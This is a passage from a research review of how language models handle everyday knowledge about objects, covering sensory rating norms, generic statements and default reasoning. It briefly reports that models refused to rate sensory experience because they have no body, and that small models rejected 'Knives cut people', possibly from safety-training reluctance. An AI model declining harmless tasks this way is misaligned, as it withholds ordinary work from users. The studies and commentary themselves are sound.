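The answer key may also contain errors. When three more people labelled a sample of 1,298 pairs of objects and descriptions, the majority label differed from the key for about 15% of them. So in some games, a description marked wrong may have fitted the object too, which would help explain why models scored no higher than 76% when they knew what the object was.

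The models do seem to infer uses in the games they win. The researchers gave four models the transcripts of games they had won and asked what the object was. The models failed to name it about nine times in ten, so they had usually found the answer without first identifying the object and recalling what it is for. They had the most difficulty with descriptions that depend on several properties at once. Across all the models, the success rate was 55% for "conducts heat", which usually only requires knowing that the object is metal, and 4% for "sinks in water", which depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it absorbs water.

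### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can know the relevant facts about an object and still give a silly answer. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 questions meant to be easy for people but to tempt a model into a mistake. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an office across the street and is deciding whether to walk or drive. In another, someone whose internet is down is deciding whether to search online for a solution or phone the provider.

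Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.3%, when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 74% with such reasoning and 71% without it, and GPT-4o scored 40%. GPT-4o was wrong on every question where an object has to be brought along, like the one about the rental car.

Tang argues that the models know you can't return a car without bringing it, but follow a rule of thumb, that people walk short distances, where it doesn't apply. This is plausible, and it fits the earlier finding that models would write that lions live in the ocean but deny it when asked. However, Tang didn't test separately whether the models had this knowledge, for example by asking each one whether a rental car must be at the office to be returned.

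The figures are also less reliable than they look. Tang describes asking each question ten times, but the published totals are out of 300, which means three times. Each of the 20 types of question would then have only 15 answers per model, so a single answer would account for a 7-percentage-point difference between two models within a type. Tang also didn't test any people, so we don't know how many would get the same questions wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points more than GPT-4o, so the results from March 2026 are a poor guide to models released since.

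Another problem with all these tests is that a good score may not mean much outside the test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined four widely used tests of common sense. One was Physical IQA, in which a model picks the better of two ways to do an everyday task, such as separating an egg yolk. They gave 23 open models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the four tests and eight other tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge.

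Scores on the common-sense tests correlated with accuracy on only a few of the other tasks, mainly identifying someone's false belief and tracking a series of physical changes. For the physical task, the scores helped predict accuracy even for held-out model families. Model size and scores on unrelated tests predicted only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the common-sense scores raised this to 45%. For most of the other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm or indirect requests, the scores helped little or inconsistently. The three best models on a common-sense test were seldom the three best on another task.

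Even the successful predictions may reflect general ability more than common sense. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its scores on grammar, mathematics and science questions, none of the correlations remained statistically reliable. With only 23 models, though, they could easily have missed a real effect. They also tried revised versions of the four tests, two with faulty questions removed and two with questions reworded, but these predicted the other tasks no better than the originals.

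## Ratings of how things look, sound, feel and are handled

Some properties are hard to judge with a yes or no. A rose and a brick both have a smell, but people notice the rose's far more. Psychologists measure such differences by asking people to rate words on numbered scales, with questions like "How much do you experience this by smelling?", and averaging the answers. Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and see how closely its ratings match people's.

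Most of these studies use two sets of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, including how pleasant, exciting, large, concrete and easy to picture a thing is. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words from 0 to 5 on how much they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five plus sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm. Both sets include abstract words like "justice" as well as words like "flower", so the results are only partly about objects.

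### How four models compared with people

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on about 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as they were in mid-2023, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The models kept replying that they had no body and couldn't sense anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead of how much "you" do.

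People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between people as their standard. For each scale, they correlated the ratings of pairs of individuals, then correlated single runs of each model with individuals. Four models and seven Glasgow scales, for example, gave 28 comparisons. The table shows in how many comparisons the model's agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with each other.

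| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory scales | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
| Six senses | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Five parts of the body | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall steeply, mostly because three models never reached the standard on the senses or the body. GPT-4 matched people on sight, touch, taste and internal sensations, but not on hearing or smell.

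This standard is easier to meet on scales where people disagree. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared view with some personal noise. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, each person's ratings correlate with the shared view at √0.40, or about 0.63, so a model needs a correlation of only 0.63 with that view to do as well. If two people's ratings correlated at 0.80, the model would need 0.89. GPT-4's ratings of dominance (how much control a word makes people feel) correlated with the human average at only 0.63, but GPT-4 still agreed with individuals better than they agreed with one another. Its ratings of touch correlated with the average at 0.76. The counts in the table therefore partly reflect how much people agree, and GPT-4 wasn't always better on non-sensory scales than on sensory ones.

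Xu and colleagues also compared how similar the words are to one another when the scales are combined. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance are included. The two OpenAI models matched people only slightly worse on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones (by 0.13 standard deviations), but much worse on the scales for actions with parts of the body (by 1.87). Google's models did badly on both the sensory and the action scales.

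The format of the questions may have made the gap larger. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions. On the Glasgow scales, a model rated a list of words on one scale at a time. For the senses, it had to return six numbers per word, in a different order from the question's list of senses. A weaker model could easily put the number for taste where the one for sight belonged. People were unlikely to make this mistake because they had a labelled row of buttons for each sense.

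GPT-3.5's answers also varied from one run to the next. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, agreement among its four runs was 0.93 for how pleasant things are, 0.28 for sight and 0.20 to 0.30 for the parts of the body. GPT-4's runs were more consistent, at 0.72 for sight, though only 0.36 for the head. Some of GPT-3.5's low scores may therefore reflect difficulty with the task more than consistent errors about what people see and do.

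GPT-4's judgments about handling objects may be closer to people's than the main results imply. To show that their results didn't depend on one set of questions, Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a scale about grasping, from an older set of ratings that covers only object concepts. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.66 on the Lancaster scale for the hand and arm. The grasping result is probably more relevant to everyday objects, since most people would find it easier to say how well a cup can be grasped than how much they experience an abstract concept like "justice" with their arms.

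### What training on images added

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The 2023 version gives these correlations with people's average ratings:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Foot and leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the non-sensory scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the sense and body scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

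GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many ways, so its higher score doesn't show that images helped. Xu and colleagues reasoned that if images did help, the gains should be largest on the scales most closely related to vision. They measured each scale's relation to vision from the human ratings. For example, how strongly people experience something by sight had a correlation of 0.69 with how easy it is to picture, but only 0.01 with how strongly they experience it by taste. Across the 18 scales, the relation to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

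This fits the idea that images help, but GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on some scales than on others. It already scored 0.90 for pleasantness, which has little to do with vision, while its score for sight was among its lowest. This difference in room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because its scores for the foot and leg were also low and rose much less. The researchers accept that they couldn't isolate the effect of images, because the companies don't disclose how they trained these models.

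Later studies found no such benefit. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can also handle sound and video, and found that GPT-4o matched people's sensory ratings no better. But GPT-4 already accepted images, so this comparison mainly tests what sound and video add. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that accept images and five that don't. The three did no better as a group on the sight scale, but they ranged from an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, so the models differed in much more than whether they accept images.

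### Lemons, bicycles and shouters

Conde and colleagues had their eight models rate words on seven Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster scales for the senses. Like Xu and colleagues, they found that models matched people's ratings less well on the sensory scales. They had hoped for correlations of 0.8 or more and called the sensory results "very poor". Even GPT-4o, the best of the eight, had much lower correlations on the sensory scales than on the Glasgow scales.

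For some words, models' ratings were far from people's. People gave "lemon" an average of 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Google's Gemma 2 9B gave it 0.01. On the Glasgow scale for concreteness, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 and "bid" 3.42, while the smallest Llama model rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50. GPT-4o exaggerated the difference, rating them 7 and 2.96.

Gemma's answer about the lemon may reflect the wording of the question rather than a mistake about lemons. Conde and colleagues kept the original wording, which asks how much "you" experience the thing by tasting, and a program that has never tasted anything could reasonably answer 0. Xu and colleagues had asked about human beings instead to avoid this problem. It makes any low rating in the later study hard to interpret.

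The choice of statistic also affects the results for taste and smell. Most words have almost no taste, so their ratings are crowded near zero. A rank correlation, which compares only the order of the words, depends heavily on whether the model puts those words in the same order as people do, even though it matters little whether "hammer" or "Tuesday" is rated as tasting stronger. An ordinary correlation gives more weight to words with strong tastes, like "lemon". Conde and colleagues calculated both and found that models did considerably better on taste and smell with the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues used rank correlations, but that should matter less for their comparison with people, because people would also disagree about the order of near-tasteless words.

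Lee and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the same Lancaster scales. They reported strong agreement with people for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though both models were more likely than people to rate things as involving several senses. Their procedure probably increased the agreement, because they chose 3,611 words that at least 95% of the human raters had known and averaged ten model answers per word. Hollander (2025), in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, also used the Lancaster instructions and concluded that models struggle. This one-paragraph conference abstract names no models and gives no correlations, so it adds little to the other studies.

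### Teaching a model to use the scales

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, tested what training on a few thousand ratings can do. Such training shouldn't be enough to supply sensory knowledge if a model lacks it because it has no body. Before any extra training, the ratings for sight from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, and no scale had a correlation much above 0.5. The confusing six-number format can't explain these scores, because the researchers asked about one word and one sense or body part at a time.

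The researchers then trained the model on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its correlations with people's ratings rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56, perhaps because most words in the training data had taste ratings below 1 and gave the model little to learn from. Before this training, the model rated "shouter" similarly across the senses and parts of the body. Afterwards, its ratings peaked for hearing and the mouth, as people's do.

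Wu and colleagues conclude that training reorganised the model's representations of words. But they only looked at its ratings, so the model may instead have learned how people use the scales. Two of their other results fit this simpler explanation. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses improved the model's English ratings, even those for parts of the body, which the Dutch data left out. Training on multiple-choice questions about colours, sounds and textures, from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), helped very little. Those questions are about the senses but give a model no practice at rating from 0 to 5.

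Under either explanation, the model must already have learned a good deal about the test words, because it couldn't have learned from ratings of other words that shouters are loud. It presumably learned this from text, and perhaps from images, but the ratings it gave before it was trained on the other words' ratings didn't reflect it.

### Reading the scales inside a model

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of knowledge inside Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024 that had learned only from text and had no extra training to follow instructions. They compared what they found with people's ratings of members of nine categories, such as animals and clothing, on scales like size, speed and danger. The ratings covered 52 pairs of a category and a scale.

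To rate animals by size, the researchers gave the model an example from each end of the scale, such as an ant and a whale. They then asked it about each other animal and recorded the numbers in one of its last layers just before it answered. Subtracting the ant's numbers from the whale's gives a direction that runs from small to large, and an animal's position along that direction is its predicted size.

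These positions correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs. The median was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human raters. Choosing the right extremes accounted for some of this agreement, but when the researchers left out those two items, 47 pairs still passed 0.5 and the median was 0.80. The correlation was weakest for clothing rated by age.

The model did worse when colour mattered. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also used its internal numbers to predict which of three objects people would call the odd one out. The predictions matched people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and people disagree enough that the best possible score was estimated at 68%. The model failed most often when people's choices depended on colour, and its seven worst properties were all colours, including yellow, green and black. It also did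 poorly on texture and shape.

This looks like reporting bias again, since people seldom write down an object's usual colour. But the comparison was also uneven, because people judged photographs while the model was given only written definitions. Someone who sees a yellow car next to a banana may group them by colour, but the model couldn't infer that car's colour from general knowledge about cars. The colour errors therefore make the model's knowledge of objects' usual colours look worse than it is.

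Two other studies suggest that language carries a lot of sensory information. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of items are in six sets of sensory data. Their judgments correlated reliably with people's in all six, though such a correlation can still leave large differences between the two. In a study led by Hiromichi Hagihara, models rated 695 words that children learn early. According to Asia Research News' *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, the models agreed fairly well with people on concreteness, how easy things are to picture, and how easily the body can interact with them. Like the result for grasping, this suggests that models can do well on physical scales when the words are familiar and the question is natural.

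### Whether knowing objects takes a body

Xu and colleagues take their results as support for the view that much of what people know comes from the body. People know flowers by smelling them and touching the petals, and writers put only some of this into words. A model that learns from text would know least about actions, because people rarely describe how they move when they use something. This view explains why GPT-4 did worst on ratings for parts of the body. It also explains why ratings for sight improved so much in models trained on images, if the images caused the improvement.

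The opposing view is that people have written so much about their experiences that a model can learn most of what it needs from text. This explains how Llama 3 could place animals by size and speed without being trained on images. It also better explains GPT-4's success with taste, since no company has trained a model on flavours, and how much GPT-4o-mini improved on words whose ratings it had not been trained on.

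Both teams cite research on people born blind, but it hasn't settled the matter. Xu and colleagues mention studies in which blind people understand colour much as sighted people do, apparently through language. Xu, Zhang and colleagues stress that blind people learn about colour mainly by inference and that their knowledge differs markedly from sighted people's. Both can be true, since someone could know how colours relate to one another, and that strawberries are red, but be less sure about the colours of things that people seldom describe.

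The two teams' results also conflict less than their titles suggest, because they used different scales. Size, which Llama 3 handled well, is one of the Glasgow scales that Xu and colleagues class as non-sensory, and GPT-4 showed no shortfall on it either. Llama 3 was not tested on ratings of bodily experience, such as how much people experience a whale through the torso. The methods also differed. One study used written ratings, and the other used the model's internal numbers, which can contain information that its answers don't reveal.

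The choice of words seems to matter less. Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern after controlling for how concrete each word is, although they saw signs that models did better on the senses when the words were concrete. Models did far better in the study's only result for grasping objects than in its result for the hand and arm, but those two scales measure different things, so the choice of words may not explain the gap.

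The models' age can't explain the conflict, because every model named in these studies dates from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o-mini did much worse than GPT-4 despite coming out more than a year later, so size probably matters more than release date. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from December 2024, did about as well as GPT-4 when Xu and colleagues added it as a check. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings came fairly close to the human limit in *The Grounding Gap*, but that study was mainly about abstract nouns.

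On balance, the results suggest that text carries most of what these scales measure, at least for familiar objects. But the scales measure rather little. They record how strongly people taste a lemon, and chocolate would also score high, so a model could match every human rating without encoding that lemons are sour and chocolate is sweet.

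## Generic statements and their exceptions

"Lemons are sour" is a generic statement, a claim about a kind of thing that doesn't specify "all", "most" or "some". Most entries in a table of feature norms amount to generic statements, such as "Ducks waddle" or "Cars have wheels". Generic statements can be true despite exceptions. People agree that tigers have stripes, for example, although some albino tigers have none.

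It is hard to say how many exceptions a generic statement can have before people reject it. In the standard example, people accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes, since male cubs don't have manes. People also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. So these judgments can't depend only on prevalence, the share of a kind that has the property.

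One explanation is that people also respond to cue validity, or how strongly a property suggests that a thing belongs to the kind. A mane is good evidence that an animal is a lion, but being male isn't. The philosopher Leslie (2012) instead stresses the content of the property, such as whether it is dangerous or characteristic of the kind.

### A rule fitted to people's ratings

In 2022, Soo Hyun Ryu and colleagues asked people to rate 84 generic statements. For "Ducks lay eggs", for example, people estimated how likely a duck is to lay eggs (prevalence, from 0 to 100) and how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck (cue validity, from −3 to 3). A separate group rated how acceptable the statement was, from −3 ("definitely reject") to 3 ("definitely accept").

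Twenty of the statements placed one category inside another, such as "Dogs are mammals", and their acceptability depended mainly on prevalence. The other 64 gave a kind some feature, and for these Ryu and colleagues found that the following rule fitted best:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is acceptability, P is prevalence and C is cue validity. Suppose only 5% of a kind's members have a property, but the property strongly suggests the kind (C = 2.5), as malaria does for mosquitoes. The rule gives −1.81 + 0.20 + 2.90 − 0.13, or about 1.2, so people should accept the statement. If the property is just as rare but is weak evidence of the kind (C = −1), the result is about −2.7, close to "definitely reject".

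| | Cue validity 2.5 | Cue validity −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 5 | 1.2 | −2.7 |
| Prevalence 95 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Because of the last term in the rule, cue validity matters much less for common properties than for rare ones. (The published coefficients have only two decimal places, so the figures for high prevalence are approximate.)

Prevalence and cue validity account for 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the 64 statements. A rule based on these two measures underestimates how readily people accept "Ducks lay eggs," since all birds lay eggs and laying them hardly identifies a bird as a duck.

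The rule also uses people's estimates of prevalence, which can be far from the true figures. A dozen of the 84 statements are like "Ducks lay eggs", where only a minority of the kind has the property, yet people put the prevalence of these properties at 69% on average. They may be overestimating how common a property is because they think of it as typical of the kind. If so, their estimates are partly a result of the judgment they are supposed to explain.

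### How twelve models rated the statements

In October 2026, Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models Ryu's questions. Ten answered directly. Six of these were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 3 and Gemma 2), and four were larger (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, reasoned before answering.

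The models rated the 84 original statements and another 732 that people had written online, such as "Raspberries are not bushes". Nobody has collected human ratings for the online statements, so they can be used to test whether a model follows the human rule, but not whether its ratings match people's.

For the 64 original statements about features, correlations between the models' acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 (OLMo 3) to 0.83 (Gemma 2). The two reasoning models, which were the newest, had correlations of only 0.68 and 0.58, although their prevalence estimates were among the closest to people's.

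Most models weighed prevalence against cue validity in the same direction as people do. Abassy and colleagues estimated the rule's last term for each model in four ways, which gave 48 estimates. Forty-three were negative, as for people. Of these, 14 were statistically reliable, while no estimate was reliably positive. The pattern became clearer when they replaced a small model's own estimates of prevalence and cue validity with averages over several models. This suggests that the small models' acceptability judgments reflected the two factors better than their explicit ratings of those factors did.

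However, a model can show the right pattern without its individual ratings being predictable from it. The researchers used prevalence and cue validity to fit the ratings of most of the 64 statements, then predicted the rest. The two factors explained about half the variation in people's ratings, but no more than 7% for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and both reasoning models. Some of this difference must come from the data, since each human rating is an average over many people, while each model gave a single whole number. Still, the two factors are little help in predicting which of these statements the newer models will accept.

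The models were also stricter than people about the statements that make up the puzzle. Ryu's participants were nearly neutral about "Lions are male" and "Ducks are female", while almost every model rejected both. The models' judgments therefore matched the philosophers' intuition more closely than ordinary people's did. The models may have learned this intuition from academic writing about generics, where both statements are stock examples.

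### Characteristic, striking and true

Abassy and colleagues then tested whether other factors could explain more of the models' ratings, including whether a property is characteristic of the kind. Most Canadians are right-handed, but people reject the statement "Canadians are right-handed", as did most of the larger models. Nearly all the models rated right-handedness as not characteristic of Canadians.

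Another factor was whether a property is striking, meaning alarming, dangerous or otherwise noteworthy. Together, the two factors raised the explained variation on the original feature statements from 18% to 44% for GPT-4.1, and from 3% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The improvement came mainly from characteristic properties, which helped only slightly on the online statements.

Some models' ratings of how characteristic a property is may partly reflect how common it is. To separate the two, the researchers compared statements like "Ducks lay eggs" with statements like "Cars have radios", which describe properties that people consider more common but less characteristic. After the researchers controlled for prevalence, seven of the twelve models reliably rated the properties in statements like the duck example as more characteristic. The other five, including both Llama models, did not.

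All the models recognised properties such as carrying malaria as striking, but this made them little more likely to accept a generic statement. Leslie's account predicts that striking properties make such statements more acceptable, especially when the property is rare. Abassy and colleagues point out that people may not fit this prediction either, because in a recent experiment danger affected people's judgments only at intermediate prevalence. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" can't settle the matter, since its high cue validity is enough to explain why people accept it.

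The small models seemed less willing to accept some statements because they described danger. Five of the six rejected "Knives cut people", although all six rated it as accurate. Safety training may have made them reluctant to endorse sentences about harm, but they accepted "Car crashes kill people", so safety training can't be the whole explanation.

To find out what else mattered, the researchers had the small models explain their ratings. Explanations for rejecting a statement often included words such as "incorrect", "misleading" and "implies all", while explanations for accepting one were more likely to include "correct" or "known". The researchers therefore had all twelve models rate how factually accurate each statement was and whether it claimed too much. Accuracy was the strongest predictor of acceptability for almost every model. For GPT-4.1, adding these two ratings raised the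 explained variation on the online feature statements from 20% to 49%.

Abassy and colleagues conclude that models judge generic statements mainly by whether they are true, and that the factors from psychology affect their answers largely through that judgment. But "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are nearly the same question, and the models answered both on a scale from −3 to 3, so we should expect the answers to be closely related. Still, models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they rated accurate. No one has asked people the accuracy question about these statements, so we don't know whether models rely on truth more than people do.

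This account also fits the newest models least well. On the online feature statements, all six factors together explained only 10% of the variation for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20% for Qwen3.8 Flash. One possible reason is that most such statements are true, so a good model would rate nearly all of them highly, leaving little variation to explain.

### Changing a model's internal state

Abassy and colleagues altered the internal numbers of the six small models to test whether a model uses one judgment to make another, which correlations between its answers don't show. They found a direction in these numbers running from inaccurate statements to accurate ones, similar to the direction from small animals to large ones in the Llama 3 study, and one for each of the other factors. They then pushed a model's numbers along one of these directions while it processed the question about acceptability,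 and recorded how its rating changed.

Pushing towards "accurate" raised acceptability in every model, by 0.59 to 2.50 points per unit of push. A unit was the typical distance of a statement from the average of all statements. Pushing towards higher prevalence or cue validity also raised acceptability, usually by less, while pushing in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11 points.

Pushing the models towards a high number on the "claims too much" scale, where a high number is a criticism, lowered acceptability in all six. This is evidence that each direction represents more than a tendency to answer with a high number.

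The researchers also tried changes of a more natural size, moving statements with low ratings on a factor to the position of statements with high ratings, and vice versa. For accuracy, the effects of these two changes differed by 0.41 to 1.79 points in five models and by almost nothing in Gemma 2. For strikingness, the difference was never more than 0.07 points. These results suggest more strongly than the correlations do that small models use something like truth when they judge generic statements, and that they make little use of danger. Larger models may work differently.

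### From "ducks" to "all ducks"

Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) found in *Do all ducks lay eggs?* that people often accept the statement "all ducks lay eggs", although it is false because drakes don't. Participants accepted such statements in about half of trials, and in almost 20% even when they had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs. They were not taking "all ducks" to mean only the females, and they still made the error when offered correct alternatives such as "some ducks do not lay eggs". In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues also found that people judged many "all" statements true, though less often than the generic versions without "all".

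A model that accepts "All ducks lay eggs" makes a mistake that people also make. To decide whether models overgeneralise more than people do, a researcher would need to compare the error rates of both on the same statements.

In *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ralethe and Buys (2022) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in missing words. They put a blank in front of statements about animals, such as "lions have manes", and checked whether the models filled it with a quantifier. BERT's top five answers were, in order, "all", "most", "some", "every" and "many". RoBERTa put "some" first and "all" third.

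Ralethe and Buys counted quantifiers as signs of overgeneralisation, including "some" and "few". But "Some lions have manes" is true, so their scores overstate the problem. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*.

The same flaw affects Ralethe and Buys's attempt to correct the models. After training on facts about animals, the models ranked quantifiers much lower, which the researchers interpreted as less overgeneralisation. RoBERTa's first choice became "male", which is right, but BERT's became "mountain", and mountain lions don't have manes. Both models also still ranked "manes" among their top three answers for what most lions have.

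Tests with newer models needed a large supply of exceptions. Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, built a system to generate them. Given "Birds can fly", it looked up kinds of bird and had GPT-2 complete a sentence such as "Penguins can't" with a word related to flying. Other programs, trained on human judgments, then removed false or irrelevant sentences. The system produced about 19,000 examples and exceptions for some 650 generic statements, with precision 12.8 percentage points higher than GPT-3's. However, its definition of an exception was so broad that "Stars produce light" counted as an exception to "Stars produce radiation", although light is a form of radiation.

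The 2024 study used a stricter definition and a new set of about 370,000 examples and exceptions, mostly about animals. Allaway and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B for the five best quantifiers to put in front of a generic statement. They counted an answer as an overgeneralisation if it included "all" or "every". The rate ranged from under 10% of statements to over 90%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt mentioned an exception. Mentioning an exception substantially lowered GPT-4's rate but raised the rates of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

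This method can overcount errors. English has only a handful of common quantifiers, so a model asked for five may include "all" even if it would not label the resulting statement true.

The second test was closer to the experiments with people. For each of 1,000 statements, the models answered separate yes/no questions about the "all" version and an exception. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly rejected the "all" version and accepted the exception 71% of the time. The other published figures imply that they accepted both about a quarter of the time, so ignorance of the exceptions explains few of their errors. Llama 2 was right only 26% of the time. It often rejected both statements, which suggests that it had trouble with the questions.

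A rate of a quarter is lower than people's 50% for "All ducks lay eggs", but the two are hard to compare because the statements and the types of exception were different. In the animal data, about 63% of the highest-ranked exceptions required some reasoning, such as that a bird with a broken wing can't fly. Someone who knows this and still says that all sparrows can fly is speaking loosely, which seems a smaller mistake than forgetting that half of all ducks are male.

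Questions that ask directly about "all" are also prone to the answer biases that affect other yes/no questions. Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, avoided this by comparing a model's probabilities. They collected statements from web pages and Reddit comments, which Abassy's team later used. For each generic statement, they checked which quantifier made the property most probable. For example, if "stripes" is more probable after "all tigers have" than after "most tigers have" or "some tigers have", the best quantifier is "all".

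Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested three Mistral models. In each model, "all" and "most" were each the best fit for about 40% of the generic statements, and "some" for about 18%. They suggest that the high share for "all" reflects overgeneralisation. That may be so, but many generic statements do hold for every member of a kind, such as "Omnivores eat both plants and animals", and the researchers didn't work out how many of theirs do. Some individual results also look wrong. The measure gave "some" for "Ocean currents carry water over long distances", which is surely true of more than just some currents.

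Unlike Abassy's ratings, these probabilities showed an effect of striking properties, at least for social groups. "All" was usually the best quantifier for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. This difference may reflect how people write about groups they dislike, so it doesn't show that a model would overgeneralize a dangerous property of an animal or a tool.

Overall, the models' probabilities tracked human judgment less closely than their written ratings did. Abassy and colleagues measured the probability that the six small models assigned to each property given its kind, and these probabilities correlated with people's acceptability ratings at 0.39 to 0.46. The models' written ratings of the same 84 statements correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. The statements had few words in common, so differences in word frequency and length probably obscured the comparison.

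### Changing an answer after an example

Learning that penguins can't fly shouldn't stop anyone from believing that birds fly. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested whether seven open models, including Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, hold on to generic statements when given exceptions. Each prompt showed the model having already agreed with a statement such as "Birds fly", then gave it an exception ("Penguins don't fly") and asked again whether birds fly.

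All seven models agreed with generic statements significantly less often after being given an exception. This looks like a difference from people, although the researchers describe it as in line with human reasoning. By their own account, people keep believing a generic statement when they learn of exceptions, while a reasoner following classical logic would give it up. The drop suggests that the models treated "Birds fly" as a claim about all birds, at least once someone had pointed out an exception.

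But the models also changed their answers for no good reason. After an irrelevant sentence, such as one about garden hoes, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Zephyr agreed with fewer than half of the everyday statements they had previously accepted. Even supporting examples, such as "Owls fly", significantly reduced agreement in every model. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral 7B, was the steadiest and still agreed more than 85% of the time after irrelevant sentences.

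Part of the drop in agreement after exceptions may be due to the repeated question, which the models could have taken as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The largest drops came with abstract statements like "Birds have property P", where Mixtral's agreement fell below 10% after a supporting example. These drops are weak evidence about what the models know about animals, because nobody can know whether birds have an unnamed property.

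### Drawing conclusions from a generic statement

Someone who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, and can just as reasonably drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Concluding that Tweety flies is called property inheritance, because Tweety gets the property from the category. It is a different inference from extending a newly learned property from one kind to another, such as from robins to sparrows. Allaway and colleagues found that the models they tested drew such conclusions about category members from generic statements, but were less consistent about revising them when given new information.

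Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2024 or earlier on 20 patterns of this type of reasoning. For one pattern, the model had to recognise that if birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety doesn't fly. Some versions used invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean", so that the model couldn't rely on what it knew about real animals. On the 15 least controversial patterns, where guessing would score 50%, the results included these:

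| | Answering directly | Change in percentage points when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | −41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 48.0% | −1.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning usually helps models, but here it lowered scores by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read some of the wrong answers and found that models had often treated a generic statement as a universal one, or insisted on strict proof when the question asked only for a reasonable conclusion. These models date from before companies routinely trained models to reason at length, so newer ones may not have this problem.

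The answer key came from experts in logic, and ordinary people might not agree with it. One question was whether "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" make it reasonable to infer that Mary isn't an adult. The expected answer was yes, but anyone who knows adults who don't drive could sensibly say no.

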